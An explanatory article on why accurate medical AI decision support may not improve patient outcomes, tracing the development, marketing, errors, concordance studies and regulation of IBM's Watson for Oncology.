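# Why an accurate recommendation may not help the patient: AI decision support in medicine

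## What accuracy measures and what a patient needs

A medical decision support system is software that advises a clinician about a particular patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. Some do one small job, such as warning that two of a patient's drugs interact. Others suggest a diagnosis, estimate the risk of a complication or rank treatments for a cancer. Older systems apply rules that experts wrote, while many newer ones learn patterns from patient records, images or text.

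In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision-support software as medical devices. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA's guidance for manufacturers, gives examples ranging from drug-interaction alerts to a ranked list of treatments for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Another example is a program that drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment, taking into account the patient's other diseases and preferences. Software is exempt from the device rules if it meets four conditions, none of which requires evidence that patients do better. One condition is that clinicians can review the basis for the advice and need not rely primarily on it.

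The clinical value of a decision support system is how much using it improves a patient's health or life, as the patient judges it. Evaluations more often report diagnostic accuracy, which is how often the system's output matches a reference standard for the patient's condition.

### Measures of accuracy

An invented case illustrates the common accuracy measures. A program reads the chest X-rays of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have pneumonia. It flags 90 of those 100, and 180 of the 900 patients without pneumonia.

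- Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the program flags: 90 of 100, or 90%.
- Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the program clears: 720 of 900, or 80%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease: 90 of 270, or 33%.
- Negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who do not have it: 720 of 730, or about 99%.

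The same program's predictive values change with how common the disease is. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients had pneumonia, the program would raise 9 true alarms and 198 false ones, and its positive predictive value would drop to about 4%.

Many programs produce a score instead of a yes or no, so somebody has to choose the cutoff for an alarm. A lower cutoff catches more sick patients but also triggers more alarms for healthy ones. The area under the curve (AUC) covers all possible cutoffs, using a curve that plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, while an AUC of 0.80 means the sick patient scores higher in 80 of 100 such pairs.

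*Artificial intelligence and triple negative breast cancer*, a 2026 review, points out that sensitivity, specificity and AUC describe only discrimination, which is how well a model separates the sick from the well. Calibration is a separate property, the agreement between predicted and observed risk. If a programming error halved every predicted risk, the patients would still be ranked in the same order, so the AUC would not change. But a doctor who treats only above a certain probability of disease (the treatment threshold) would then miss some patients who should have been treated.

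These figures also depend on where and when they are measured. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) describes an algorithm for diabetic eye disease that had 87% sensitivity in validation. In public-health settings in northern India, its sensitivity was 60–80% and its specificity fell as low as 14%, which means false alarms for 86 of every 100 people without the disease. Performance dropped partly because the cameras in routine use took poorer images.

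Timing matters as much in Mirugwe's other case, the Epic Sepsis Model, which many hospitals use to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. The figure fell to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. Mirugwe concludes that the model had learned to detect the clinicians' suspicion rather than the patients' physiology. Even an accurate warning may add little if the doctor already suspects sepsis.

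### Why treatment advice is harder to check

Doctors can usually check a diagnosis against other evidence. If a program classifies a lump as cancer, a pathologist can examine the tissue. No laboratory test can show in the same way that a drug was the right choice for one patient, because nobody sees what the alternative would have done. Trials can establish which drug works better on average, and guidelines build on trials, but neither settles which drug is better for a particular patient.

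Evaluators compare an AI system's treatment advice with guidelines or expert judgment. One measure, concordance, is the share of cases in which the system's advice matches the treatment doctors chose. Evaluators commonly used it to assess Watson for Oncology, the cancer-treatment software that IBM sold to hospitals in the 2010s.

A system that agrees with a standard also repeats the standard's errors. Scott and Glasziou (2012) write in *Improving effectiveness of clinical medicine* that 20% to 30% of clinical interventions may be unnecessary or even harmful. A system that fully agreed with ordinary practice would recommend those too. Guidelines are a better standard, though they sometimes conflict. Disagreement with a standard doesn't prove an error either, since two treatments can both be reasonable.

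### From a correct output to a better outcome

Imaging researchers have often treated accuracy as a stand-in for patient outcomes, assuming that a correct diagnosis leads to a treatment that helps. *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology*, a 2026 review, calls this assumption "often invalid". Several steps must follow an AI system's output before the patient benefits, and each can fail even when the output is correct.

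Advice can help the patient only if the clinician sees it and accepts it. At one large health system, according to Mirugwe, staff acknowledged only 13% of the sepsis model's alerts in 2023, a figure that reflects alert fatigue and workload as much as the model's failings. Doctors also need to recognize when the advice is wrong. *The accuracy–utility gap* (Battiato, Montoya Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in samples. In about 7% of consultations, experts abandoned a correct assessment after receiving wrong AI advice.

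The treatment has to suit the patient's other conditions. An anti-inflammatory painkiller is a standard treatment for arthritis pain, but a poor choice for someone whose kidneys are failing. A program that considered only the arthritis and recommended the painkiller would still be scored as correct.

The patient has to be able to obtain the treatment and pay for it. The country's regulator may not have approved the drug, the hospital may not stock it, or the insurer may refuse to cover it for this use. None of these obstacles depends on whether the drug is the best one for the disease.

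The patient has to want the treatment and keep taking it. Some people decline a few extra months of life if they would have to spend them in a clinic. Scott and Glasziou report that among those who do agree, adherence to appropriate care averages no more than 50%.

Finally, the treatment has to work for the patient. Trials report average results, and a drug that helps most participants will still do nothing for some.

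Scott and Glasziou compare the path from research to patient care to a leaky pipe with seven joints. The clinician must know the research, accept it, apply it to the right patients, feel able to deliver the treatment and remember to act; the patient must agree to the treatment and then adhere to it. They link these leaks to findings that, on average, clinicians and patients routinely follow no more than a third of guideline recommendations, and that no more than 60% of patients at any one time receive appropriate care by current scientific standards. Their list doesn't include whether a drug is approved or covered by insurance, although a patient can drop out at that stage as easily as at any other.

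### The levels of efficacy

Radiologists faced this problem long before they had AI. *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (Fryback and Thornbury, 1991), the classic statement of it, arranges studies of imaging in six levels. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the levels to AI software, and the right-hand column below gives some of their typical measures. The last row uses quality-adjusted life years, which are years of life weighted by how good the person's health is.

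| Level | Subject of the study | Typical measure for AI software |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical | Quality of the image, or reliability of the software | Reproducibility, error rate |
| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | Whether the reading is correct | Sensitivity, specificity, AUC |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | Whether the doctor's diagnosis changes | Radiologists' performance with and without AI |
| 4. Therapeutic | Whether the treatment plan changes | Effect on treatment or follow-up tests |
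| 5. Patient outcome | Whether patients do better | Quality of life, illness, survival |
| 6. Societal | Costs and benefits to society | Cost per quality-adjusted life year |

Fryback and Thornbury call efficacy at each lower level "logically necessary, but not sufficient" for efficacy at the levels above it. A scan too blurred to read cannot improve anybody's treatment, but even a sharp scan, read correctly, does not change the treatment if the doctor would have prescribed the same pills anyway.

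*Radiology in the era of value-based healthcare*, a 2020 statement by six radiology societies, compares two patients. A 42-year-old with two weeks of ordinary back pain gets an excellent MRI, which a highly trained radiologist reads. A 25-year-old painter who has fallen off a ladder gets a head CT of average quality. The MRI does well on technical quality and accuracy, but it may bring less benefit than the CT, because the CT is far more likely to affect what the doctors do next.

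Most research on medical AI still addresses only the lower levels of the table. Antonissen and colleagues searched for evidence on 173 radiology AI products certified for sale in Europe, with papers up to March 2023. Of the 421 papers they added to an earlier review from 2020, 57% measured diagnostic accuracy and about 24% addressed any of the four levels above it, nearly the same share as in the earlier review. They found no peer-reviewed papers for 34% of the products. The evidence on skin cancer is similar. *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics*, a 2026 review, identified only one study in which better diagnostic processes led to a measurable clinical gain, namely fewer unnecessary biopsies or excisions.

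The levels are now used beyond imaging. Medicare, the US public insurer, uses them along with other frameworks to decide what to pay for, according to *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2025 article on tests for infectious disease. Manufacturers' trials for the FDA mostly cover technical quality and accuracy, so a test can reach the market without the evidence an insurer wants. A 2024 adaptation for AI, *Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)*, adds a seventh level, "local efficacy", because a system that helped patients in one hospital may not help those in another.

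### An invented example

The distinction between levels is logical and does not measure how large the losses are. A calculation with invented figures helps illustrate their size. Suppose 100 patients each receive one treatment recommendation, the five rates below are independent, and the treatment works for everyone who takes it.

| Step | Share of cases in which it succeeds | Patients left | Patients who would benefit if this step alone never failed |
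|---|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | 90% | 90 | 41 |
| It is medically suitable | 85% | 77 | 43 |
| The treatment is available | 80% | 61 | 46 |
| The patient can afford it | 75% | 46 | 49 |
| The patient accepts it | 80% | 37 | 46 |

The product 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.80 is 0.367, so about 37 of the 100 patients benefit from a system that is right nine times in ten. Perfect accuracy would raise the number only to about 41, while full affordability would raise it to about 49. Perfecting a step divides the total by that step's current rate, so perfecting the step with the lowest rate always gives the largest gain. Accuracy is not sufficient, but it is necessary, because at zero accuracy no patients would benefit, however cheap and welcome the treatments were.

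A less accurate system can help more patients, so choosing a system on accuracy alone can lead to the wrong choice. On the same assumptions, a system that was right in only 80% of cases, but recommended nothing the patient could not afford, would help about 44 patients.

Public health researchers have done this kind of multiplication with real data for decades. Karim and de Savigny (2023), in *Effective Coverage in Health Systems*, trace it to a 1985 paper by Peter Tugwell and colleagues, who combined coverage, diagnostic accuracy, the provider's compliance with guidelines, the patient's adherence and the efficacy of the treatment. In typical results, fewer than 20% of the people in need benefit from treatments with an efficacy above 80%. According to *Effective Coverage and Systems Effectiveness for Malaria Case Management* (2015), the usual first-line malaria drug clears nearly 100% of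 infections under proper treatment. Yet a study of 43 African countries, cited in *What Africa can do to accelerate and sustain progress against malaria* (2022), found that coverage ranged from 8% to 72% after allowing for such losses.

Real steps are seldom independent, so Tugwell's group used conditional probabilities, calculating the rate at each step only among the patients who got through the one before. With the invented rates above, the number of patients who benefit could range from 10, if every loss fell on a different person, to 75, if the losses all fell on the same people.

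The sum also leaves out the harm that wrong advice can do. If 5 of the 10 patients with wrong advice took a damaging drug, those 5 would have to be weighed against the 37, and better accuracy would be worth more than the table suggests. On the other hand, some failures matter less than the sum implies, because doctors can fall back on other treatments or their own judgment. A patient who cannot afford the recommended drug may get an older one that works almost as well, and a doctor who learns that a system is always wrong will ignore it and treat patients as before. A system's clinical value therefore depends on how its results compare with ordinary care. If the doctors would have chosen the same treatment unaided for 30 of the 37 patients, the system made a difference to 7.

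## How Watson for Oncology was built and sold

IBM built Watson, a question-answering system, to compete on the television quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where it beat two human champions in 2011. In March 2012 Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, announced that it would work with IBM to turn Watson into a decision support system for cancer treatment, which became Watson for Oncology.

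The partners wanted to spread expertise beyond specialized centers. Mark Kris, a lung cancer specialist who helped lead the project, noted that 85% of cancer patients are treated outside these centers, and that new developments can take years to reach their doctors. The partners planned to combine Watson's ability to process ordinary language with the hospital's clinical knowledge and its "vast repository of cancer case histories". They started with lung, breast and prostate cancer, with pilots due in late 2012 and wider distribution in late 2013.

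In February 2013 IBM, the hospital and the insurer WellPoint presented a first commercial version for lung cancer. Memorial Sloan Kettering's press release, *IBM Watson Hard At Work*, said that Watson had taken in more than 600,000 pieces of medical evidence and two million pages of text from journals and trials, and that it could sift through 1.5 million patient records, including outcomes, in seconds. Watson for Oncology did not learn from what had happened to past patients, though a doctor who read the press release could reasonably have expected it to.

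### How a case became a recommendation

Someone at the hospital first had to enter the case, because Watson was not yet pulling all the necessary details from the electronic record by itself. Andrew Seidman, a breast cancer specialist and one of Watson's lead trainers, said this took five to seven minutes per patient, according to The ASCO Post's *Computer-based support may allow physicians to spend more time on human aspects*.

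The form covered much more than the tumor. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021), a paper with IBM co-authors, describes 270 attributes for breast cancer alone, including family history, comorbidities (the patient's other diseases), genetic profile, earlier treatment and how well the major organs work. The software used whichever attributes were relevant to the case. It handled the patient's own wishes less well. Seidman listed "making sure the patient's voice is heard" among the work still to do, particularly when treatment could no longer cure.

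If the software didn't cover a case, it returned no treatment and marked the case as out of scope. Otherwise it produced a list of options within a minute, according to *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology*, a study from a Chinese lung cancer center. Each option had one of three grades:

- "Recommended", in green, meant that strong evidence supported the treatment.
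- "For consideration", in yellow or amber, meant a suitable alternative that an oncologist might choose on clinical judgment.
- "Not recommended", in red, meant that the patient had a contraindication (a specific reason not to use the treatment) or that strong evidence counted against it.

For drug treatments, the software also gave the dose, the likely side effects and how to manage them, according to another Chinese study, *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*.

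Doctors could open published studies that supported the treatment options, so it was easy to assume that Watson had analyzed those studies to rank the treatments. An IBM illustration in The ASCO Post's *How Watson for Oncology Is Advancing Personalized Patient Care* gave the same impression. Its caption described Watson as ranking treatments by the level of supporting evidence, as curated by Memorial Sloan Kettering.

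The health news site STAT, however, investigated the product in September 2017 and found that its recommendations came entirely from training by the hospital's doctors, while the literature search only supplied supporting documents. Scientific American reprinted the article as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*.

Watson recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for some patients of Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes. Kang normally used taxanes only when the cancer had spread to the nodes. The supporting study was about patients whose cancer had spread that far, so it gave him no reason to use the drug in the others, and the software offered no other explanation. Users also could not work out the reasoning from the grade, because IBM kept the scoring algorithms confidential (Kim, Woo and colleagues,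 2019, *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer*).

### Grades set by a few specialists

According to Chief Healthcare Executive's *Watson for Oncology is Learning Daily, but Still Lacking Validation*, the hospital's oncologists and the software each graded the possible treatments for each training case green, yellow or red. They disagreed most often between yellow and green, but the team dreaded disagreements between red and green. When the software made a mistake, doctors and engineers looked for the cause and made changes. Seidman said that human judgment was usually better, but that "sometimes we realize, 'Watson got that one right and we got it wrong.'"

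A recommendation from Watson counted as right if the doctors agreed with it on reflection. Scientific American reports that the training taught Watson which treatments the hospital's physicians preferred, but did not teach it to base its advice on whether patients had lived, died or outlived similar patients.

STAT's reporters sat in on a session about bladder cancer with five IBM engineers and three oncologists, who specialized in surgery, radiation and drug treatment. The group discussed patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. One option was to remove the bladder, but the surgeon, Tim Donahue, said that the operation seldom cured such patients and, in his experience, was not associated with longer survival. Another option was more chemotherapy combined with radiation. Marisa Kollmeier, the radiation oncologist, said, "you don't know if something should be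 in green without evidence." Many of these decisions had no randomized trial to guide them.

The software still needed a grade, so the doctors kept working through the scenarios. Large bodies of evidence backed some of their answers, while others fell into a gray area or depended on what the patient would want. Two people with identical tumors can reasonably disagree about whether to lose the bladder for a small chance of benefit, but the doctors in the session had to choose a color before either person had seen a doctor. A user in another country would then see the same green whether it was based on several large trials or on the views of three people in Manhattan.

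Seidman defended the method. The hospital used trials where they existed and otherwise, he said, had an "unapologetic bias" toward its own experience, which he considered the next best thing to a randomized trial. Doctors who rarely see an uncommon cancer could then draw on colleagues who had treated thousands of patients. This is a good argument for giving those doctors the advice, since they have to decide somehow and a specialist's opinion is likely to be better than a guess. But it supports presenting the advice as one hospital's opinion, which is not how IBM defined a green grade.

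Relying on expert training also made Watson slow to update. Kris told STAT that treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had recently changed worldwide within a week, after a single conference presentation. Watson couldn't be updated that quickly, because people first had to enter the new literature and cases.

### The internal slides

STAT's second investigation, *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (July 2018), drew on two slide presentations from June and July 2017. Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM's Watson Health division, gave them before leaving the company that August. The article gives the number of training cases for eight cancers, including 635 for lung cancer, the most of any, and 106 for ovarian cancer. According to the slides, one or two doctors trained the system for each type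 of cancer, and nobody had consulted a statistician about how many cases it needed. The cases were "synthetic", meaning the hospital's doctors had invented the patients.

These training sets were small compared with the number of ways patients can differ. Seven yes-or-no facts about a patient can combine in 128 ways, which is more than the number of ovarian cases. Ten facts give 1,024 combinations, more than the number of lung cases, and the breast cancer form had 270 attributes. Doctors can learn a rule without seeing every combination, and software can apply one if somebody builds it in. Still, with so few cases, many unusual patients would have had no close match in the training set.

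Memorial Sloan Kettering told STAT that its team had started with historical cases in 2014, but that IBM decided synthetic cases, designed to represent groups of the hospital's real patients, suited the product better. The hospital explained that standards of care change so fast that old records don't necessarily reflect the newest treatments. Synthetic cases also let the doctors include several treatment options, whereas a record contains only what one patient received. Nathan Levitan, chief medical officer for IBM's cancer and genomics products, added in The ASCO Post's *Confronting the Criticisms Facing Watson for Oncology* that training on past records could introduce a bias from the particular patients who happened to come to the hospital.

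These reasons are sensible, since a system trained on five-year-old decisions would recommend five-year-old treatments. Some of the outside experts STAT interviewed also thought hypothetical patients could work if they were representative, and one of them, Jonathan Chen of Stanford, wanted to see that validated. But invented patients have no outcomes, so the cases could teach the software only what the people who wrote them would have prescribed. The cases were also only as complicated as their writers made them, while real patients come with complications such as kidney disease, missing tests and other prescriptions.

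Accounts of the training differ. Seidman said in 2017 that some training cases were real, and the engineers in the bladder cancer project planned to feed in real cases later. IBM claimed much more in public. In February 2017 its website said Watson for Oncology analyzed patient data against "thousands of historical cases". In 2018 John Kelly, a senior vice president, said that Watson had ingested all of the hospital's data, "historic patients and results". Researchers picked up the same idea, and Kim and colleagues attributed the ranking to training on thousands of clinical cases from Memorial Sloan Kettering. Doctors who believed this had reason to trust the output more than was justified.

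### Bevacizumab for a bleeding patient

One example in Norden's slides later became well known. The patient was a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Watson recommended combination chemotherapy and bevacizumab (Avastin), a drug that blocks the growth of the blood vessels feeding a tumor. Bevacizumab can cause severe or fatal hemorrhage, and its label carried a boxed warning, the most serious kind in the United States, against giving it to patients with serious bleeding.

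Chemotherapy with bevacizumab would have been a reasonable choice for many people with the same type of cancer, but one fact in this man's case description ruled it out. The treatment should have been graded red under Watson's own definitions, because red was the grade for treatments with a specific contraindication.

This mistake contradicted the textbook, and a simple program that checks prescriptions against drug labels could have caught it. It was a failure of accuracy, unlike recommendations that match the textbook but overlook cost, approval or the patient's wishes.

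Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed the recommendation had come up in IBM's testing of the system and did not involve a real patient. The hospital called this an important distinction, and it is, because testers feed software difficult cases to find such errors. STAT found no mention of patient harm in the slides. A single example also cannot show how often the software was wrong. In 2019, Levitan said that there had been isolated errors among tens of thousands of correct recommendations, and that IBM's quality checks had caught and corrected the errors before they reached a patient.

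His account doesn't entirely fit the slides. According to them, both customers and IBM's specialists had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". Customers see only what IBM has released. The slides also included criticism that the hospital's advice departed in places from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of US cancer centers whose recommendations many oncologists follow.

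IBM replied that this account was out of date. *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018) quotes a company statement citing 11 software releases in the past year, which had added national guidelines for cancers including colon and liver. In his slides, Norden had similarly suggested starting from standard guidelines, adapting them to each country and labeling the New York hospital's own preferences as such. By 2019, according to Levitan, IBM was adding American and Chinese guidelines and adjusting the options to the drugs available locally. These changes could have removed many of the errors, but IBM gave no figures on how many remained.

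### Customers and the end of the business

Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products they bought, and some also paid for consultants or for a link to their records system. When STAT first investigated, more than 50 hospitals, mostly outside the United States, had agreements to use Watson for Oncology. By July 2018, IBM reported 230 hospitals using its cancer and genomics products and more than 84,000 patients.

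Watson's benefit to a hospital depended on the doctors it already had. Jupiter Medical Center in Florida was one of two American hospitals that had adopted the system by September 2017. A nurse there spent about 90 minutes a week typing in cases. For a 73-year-old with lung cancer, Watson suggested a chemotherapy regimen that the oncologists had already picked out. One of them said that the accompanying articles had made him more confident, but that he had learned nothing new from the software. On Fryback and Thornbury's levels, the advice was acceptable but did not change the treatment plan. According to the slides, another Jupiter doctor privately told IBM that the hospital had bought the product "for marketing" and couldn't use it for most cases.

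A hospital in Mongolia's capital had no cancer specialists. Its doctors followed Watson's suggestions almost every time, according to Nan Chen, who ran the Watson program at a Thai hospital whose owner also held a majority stake in the Mongolian one. Watson's potential benefit and danger were probably both greatest here. Without it, patients would be treated by generalists with little cancer training. IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering both stressed that the treating physician made the final decision, but a generalist is much less likely than an oncologist to notice that a grade is wrong. STAT reported no figures on whether the patients lived longer.

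Some customers also misunderstood whose advice they were buying. The head of chest cancer care at Jupiter told patients that Watson offered "a worldwide consultation". The chief executive of a New Jersey hospital group thought Watson's database covered how doctors around the world treat colon cancer and which treatments had worked best. Hospitals in Denmark and the Netherlands did not adopt Watson because they considered its advice too dependent on a few American doctors. In South Korea, researchers found that the national insurance system didn't cover the treatment Watson recommended most often for breast cancer.

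People often confuse Watson for Oncology with a separate project at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which used IBM's technology to build its own adviser, first for leukemia and then for lung cancer. The center spent more than $62 million before putting the project on hold. University auditors faulted how the center bought services and managed contracts. Xconomy's *UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project* reports the project leader's reply that the system was a technical success. The auditors did not assess the system's scientific or functional capabilities, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*, so the episode is not evidence about the quality of the system's medical advice.

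IBM never built the business it had hoped for. In January 2022 it agreed to sell much of Watson Health to Francisco Partners, a private equity firm, for a reported $1 billion. The sale closed that June, and the business took the name Merative.

### Proof of benefit before sale

Regulators in South Korea and the United States did not require a clinical trial before IBM sold Watson for Oncology to hospitals, according to Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean investor and author on medical AI who spoke to STAT. By September 2017 the published research consisted of conference abstracts, most of them on concordance between Watson's recommendations and doctors', and IBM had not completed any study of the effect on patients. Kris acknowledged in 2017, "I can't give you a clinical trial result yet." Seidman said the field still needed two studies, one on whether Watson changed doctors' decisions and one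 on whether patients then did better.

Norden rejected the idea that IBM should have run a trial first. He told STAT that nobody has tested parachutes in a randomized trial because their value is obvious, and he thought the value of bringing the best information to medical decisions was obvious too. The comparison is weak because people who jump from a plane without a parachute almost always die, so the survival of those who use one is enough to show that it works. Cancer patients without Watson still had doctors, guidelines and drugs, so any benefit the software added was probably too small to detect without a careful comparison. Pilar Ossorio, a professor of law and bioethics, argued that a company should have to prove that such a product is safe and effective before selling it.

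IBM also had a commercial reason to avoid a trial. Choi pointed out that a weak result would have hurt a product already on sale. Inside the company, Norden called a rigorous study "a very high-risk endeavor that could be embarrassing at best".

The four conditions that exempt decision-support software from the US device rules come from the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, as the FDA explains. In full, they are:

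1. It does not analyze medical images or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information about the patient or from sources such as guidelines and studies.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for the recommendations independently.

The FDA's current guidance, from January 2026, describes a program much like Watson that ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient using a database of clinical studies. The FDA would not treat it as a device as long as doctors can see the full studies, the basis of the ranking and the warnings on the drugs' labels. A similar program for depression that omits the full studies and the label warnings does count as a device.

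Watson as STAT described it in 2017 would have had trouble meeting the fourth condition. Its ranking came from specialists' preferences, its scoring was confidential, and the studies it displayed were not the source of its advice. The FDA accepts an expert panel as a basis for recommendations, so IBM might have met the condition by stating clearly who had set the grades and on how many cases. Showing the label warning beside bevacizumab would also have given a doctor a chance to catch the error. But IBM could have complied fully without evidence that Watson helped patients live longer or better. The FDA recommends that developers describe the studies validating their software, but those studies need not measure anything beyond accuracy.

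How the rules apply to newer AI systems is less settled. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds that the FDA has not squarely addressed how AI products can meet the four conditions. The agency now tolerates software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, but it hasn't defined how a developer should establish that. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on regulating medical devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. Patients, providers and manufacturers sent hundreds, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

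The European Union requires more before sale. Under its Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that informs treatment decisions generally counts as a device, and an outside body has to assess it. The strictest class covers software whose errors could lead to death or permanent damage, which could well include software that recommends cancer drugs. Manufacturers must present a clinical evaluation showing that the benefits outweigh the risks. However, the regulation counts better patient management as a clinical benefit, as well as better health, so a manufacturer may be able to comply without a trial that measures how long patients live or how they feel. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for such software, including data quality and human oversight, but it doesn't require a trial of patient outcomes either.

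## What agreement with doctors showed about Watson

Hospitals judged Watson for Oncology mainly by its concordance, or how often it agreed with their own doctors, because no trial had measured patient outcomes. A concordance study usually starts with patients a hospital has already treated. A doctor or nurse enters each case into Watson, and researchers check how Watson grades the treatment the doctors chose. In most studies, "recommended" and "for consideration" both count as agreement. A case counts as disagreement if Watson grades the treatment "not recommended" or doesn't list it.

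These studies are quick and cheap because researchers can use old records and don't have to wait to see how long patients live. In Business Insider's *Here's how often IBM's Watson agrees with doctors* (2017), Norden, who was still at IBM, said concordance was not "the ultimate endpoint we're interested in", but that IBM could get to it relatively quickly.

### Bengaluru and Copenhagen

The best-known study came from Manipal Hospitals in Bengaluru, India, which has a weekly tumor board of 12 to 15 specialists. S. P. Somashekhar and colleagues compared the board's decisions in 638 breast cancer cases from 2014 to 2016 with the advice Watson gave in 2016. IBM reported that Watson's advice matched 73% of the original decisions. Agreement rose to 90% after the board reconsidered the cases where the two differed, in what The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, describes as a blinded re-review.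 The 2018 paper on the study reported 93% agreement (62% "recommended" and 31% "for consideration"), according to *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, a review of 31 studies by Oehring, Ramasetti and colleagues (2023).

The board had good reason to review its old decisions, because treatment standards had changed since 2014 and a mismatch with Watson's newer advice could simply reflect the date. But it reconsidered only the cases where the two disagreed, so the review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A fair update would have covered all 638 cases, or a random sample of them.

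Agreement for particular groups of patients also depends on the method of counting. *SABCS 2016*, the ASCO Post's report on Somashekhar's first presentation of the study, gives agreement of nearly 80% for cancer that had not spread and 45% for metastatic cancer. The published paper gives 86% for metastatic (stage IV) cancer. Both of the report's figures are below the overall 90%, so they must come from a different count, perhaps one from before the second look or one limited to "recommended" treatments.

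In *Journal Review*, a critique of the published paper, Coiera (2018) pointed out further limits on the 93% agreement figure. The hospital's own staff had read the cases and extracted the data in the form Watson needed, and the researchers had excluded certain breast cancers. A hospital with messier records and a full range of patients might not get the same result.

Oncologists at Rigshospitalet, a leading hospital in Copenhagen, agreed with Watson much less often, in about 33% of cases, according to an unpublished figure reported by Scientific American. The hospital decided not to buy the system. Leif Jensen, who directs the center that includes the oncology department, complained that Watson gave too much weight to American studies and too little to large European ones.

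The Danish test had only 31 invented patients, so chance alone could have moved the result by some 15 percentage points either way. The doctors also counted only full agreement. They found Watson's advice acceptable in roughly another third of cases, and counting those would have doubled the agreement rate. They considered the advice in the remaining third seriously flawed.

### One study, two results

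Kim and colleagues compared Watson with the tumor board at Gachon University Gil Medical Center in South Korea for 69 patients with colorectal cancer. Watson graded the board's treatment "recommended" in 32 cases and "for consideration" in another 28. Concordance was therefore 46.4% if only "recommended" counted as agreement, and 87.0% if both grades did.

The paper's text and tables differ on some figures, and this section uses those in the tables. The conclusion gives the higher rate as 88.4%, but the table shows 60 of 69 patients, or 87.0%. Agreement between Watson and the NCCN guidelines is 88.4% in the text and 92.8% in the table. The lower figure probably covers only the "recommended" options.

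Either definition can be reasonable. A hospital should count both grades if it wants to know how often Watson rates its treatments as acceptable. It should count only "recommended" if it wants to know how often its doctors' choice is among the treatments Watson rates highest.

Counting both grades as agreement makes a high score easy to get. The Korean board's choices matched the NCCN guidelines in 67 of the 69 cases, or 97.1%. A program that graded every treatment in those guidelines "for consideration" would have scored the same 97.1%, ten percentage points higher than Watson, without helping anyone choose among the several regimens that guidelines often allow for the same patient.

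### Pooling the studies

Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, combined nine studies with 2,463 patients. Watson and doctors agreed in 52.7% of cases when only "recommended" treatments were counted. The paper's headline figure of 81.5% also counts treatments graded "for consideration". It covers eight of the studies, with 1,807 patients, because the ninth had not reported the "for consideration" cases separately. The 81.5% is itself uncertain, because the text gives 1,473 agreements but the paper's breakdown by stage adds up to 1,522, which would make the rate 84.2%.

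More than half of those 1,807 patients came from Manipal. Besides the 638 with breast cancer, the meta-analysis includes 362 Manipal patients with lung, colon or rectal cancer. Business Insider reports that agreement for these patients was 96.4% in lung cancer, 81% in colon cancer and 92.7% in rectal cancer. Calculated from these percentages and the breakdown by stage, agreement was about 92% among Manipal's patients and about 75% among the others.

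In the review by Oehring and colleagues, concordance for gastric cancer alone ranges from 12% at one Chinese center to about 88% at a Korean hospital, so a new hospital can predict little about its own concordance from a pooled average. The review also mixes different comparisons. Some researchers compared Watson with a tumor board, others with the treatment patients had actually received, and one group with a national guideline.

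### A blinded comparison in Bangkok

Doctors may favor their own hospital's treatment when they know which option came from a computer. Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok tried to prevent this when it evaluated Watson. Staff paired the treatment each patient had received with an option Watson recommended. A panel of the hospital's oncologists then judged only the pairs in which the two treatments differed, without knowing which one Watson had recommended.

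The hospital's first report, a conference abstract, covered 228 pairs, of which 174 were identical. In the other 54, the panel mostly considered the two options equally acceptable, but preferred Watson's 10 times and the hospital's 9 times. This is better evidence than a simple concordance rate, because a disagreement did not automatically count against Watson. When doctors explained why they departed from Watson's advice, 20% of the reasons were the patient's preference and 10% were the treatment's availability.

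The full paper, by Suwanvecho and colleagues, has more pairs and is less favorable to Watson:

| Panel's judgment | First report (228 pairs) | Full paper (313 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Identical treatments, not reviewed | 174 | 166 |
| Different but equally acceptable | 28 | 21 |
| Watson's option preferred | 10 | 18 |
| Hospital's treatment preferred | 9 | 14 |
| Only Watson's option unacceptable | Not given separately | 47 |
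| Only the hospital's treatment unacceptable | Not given separately | 19 |
| Both unacceptable | 7 | 28 |

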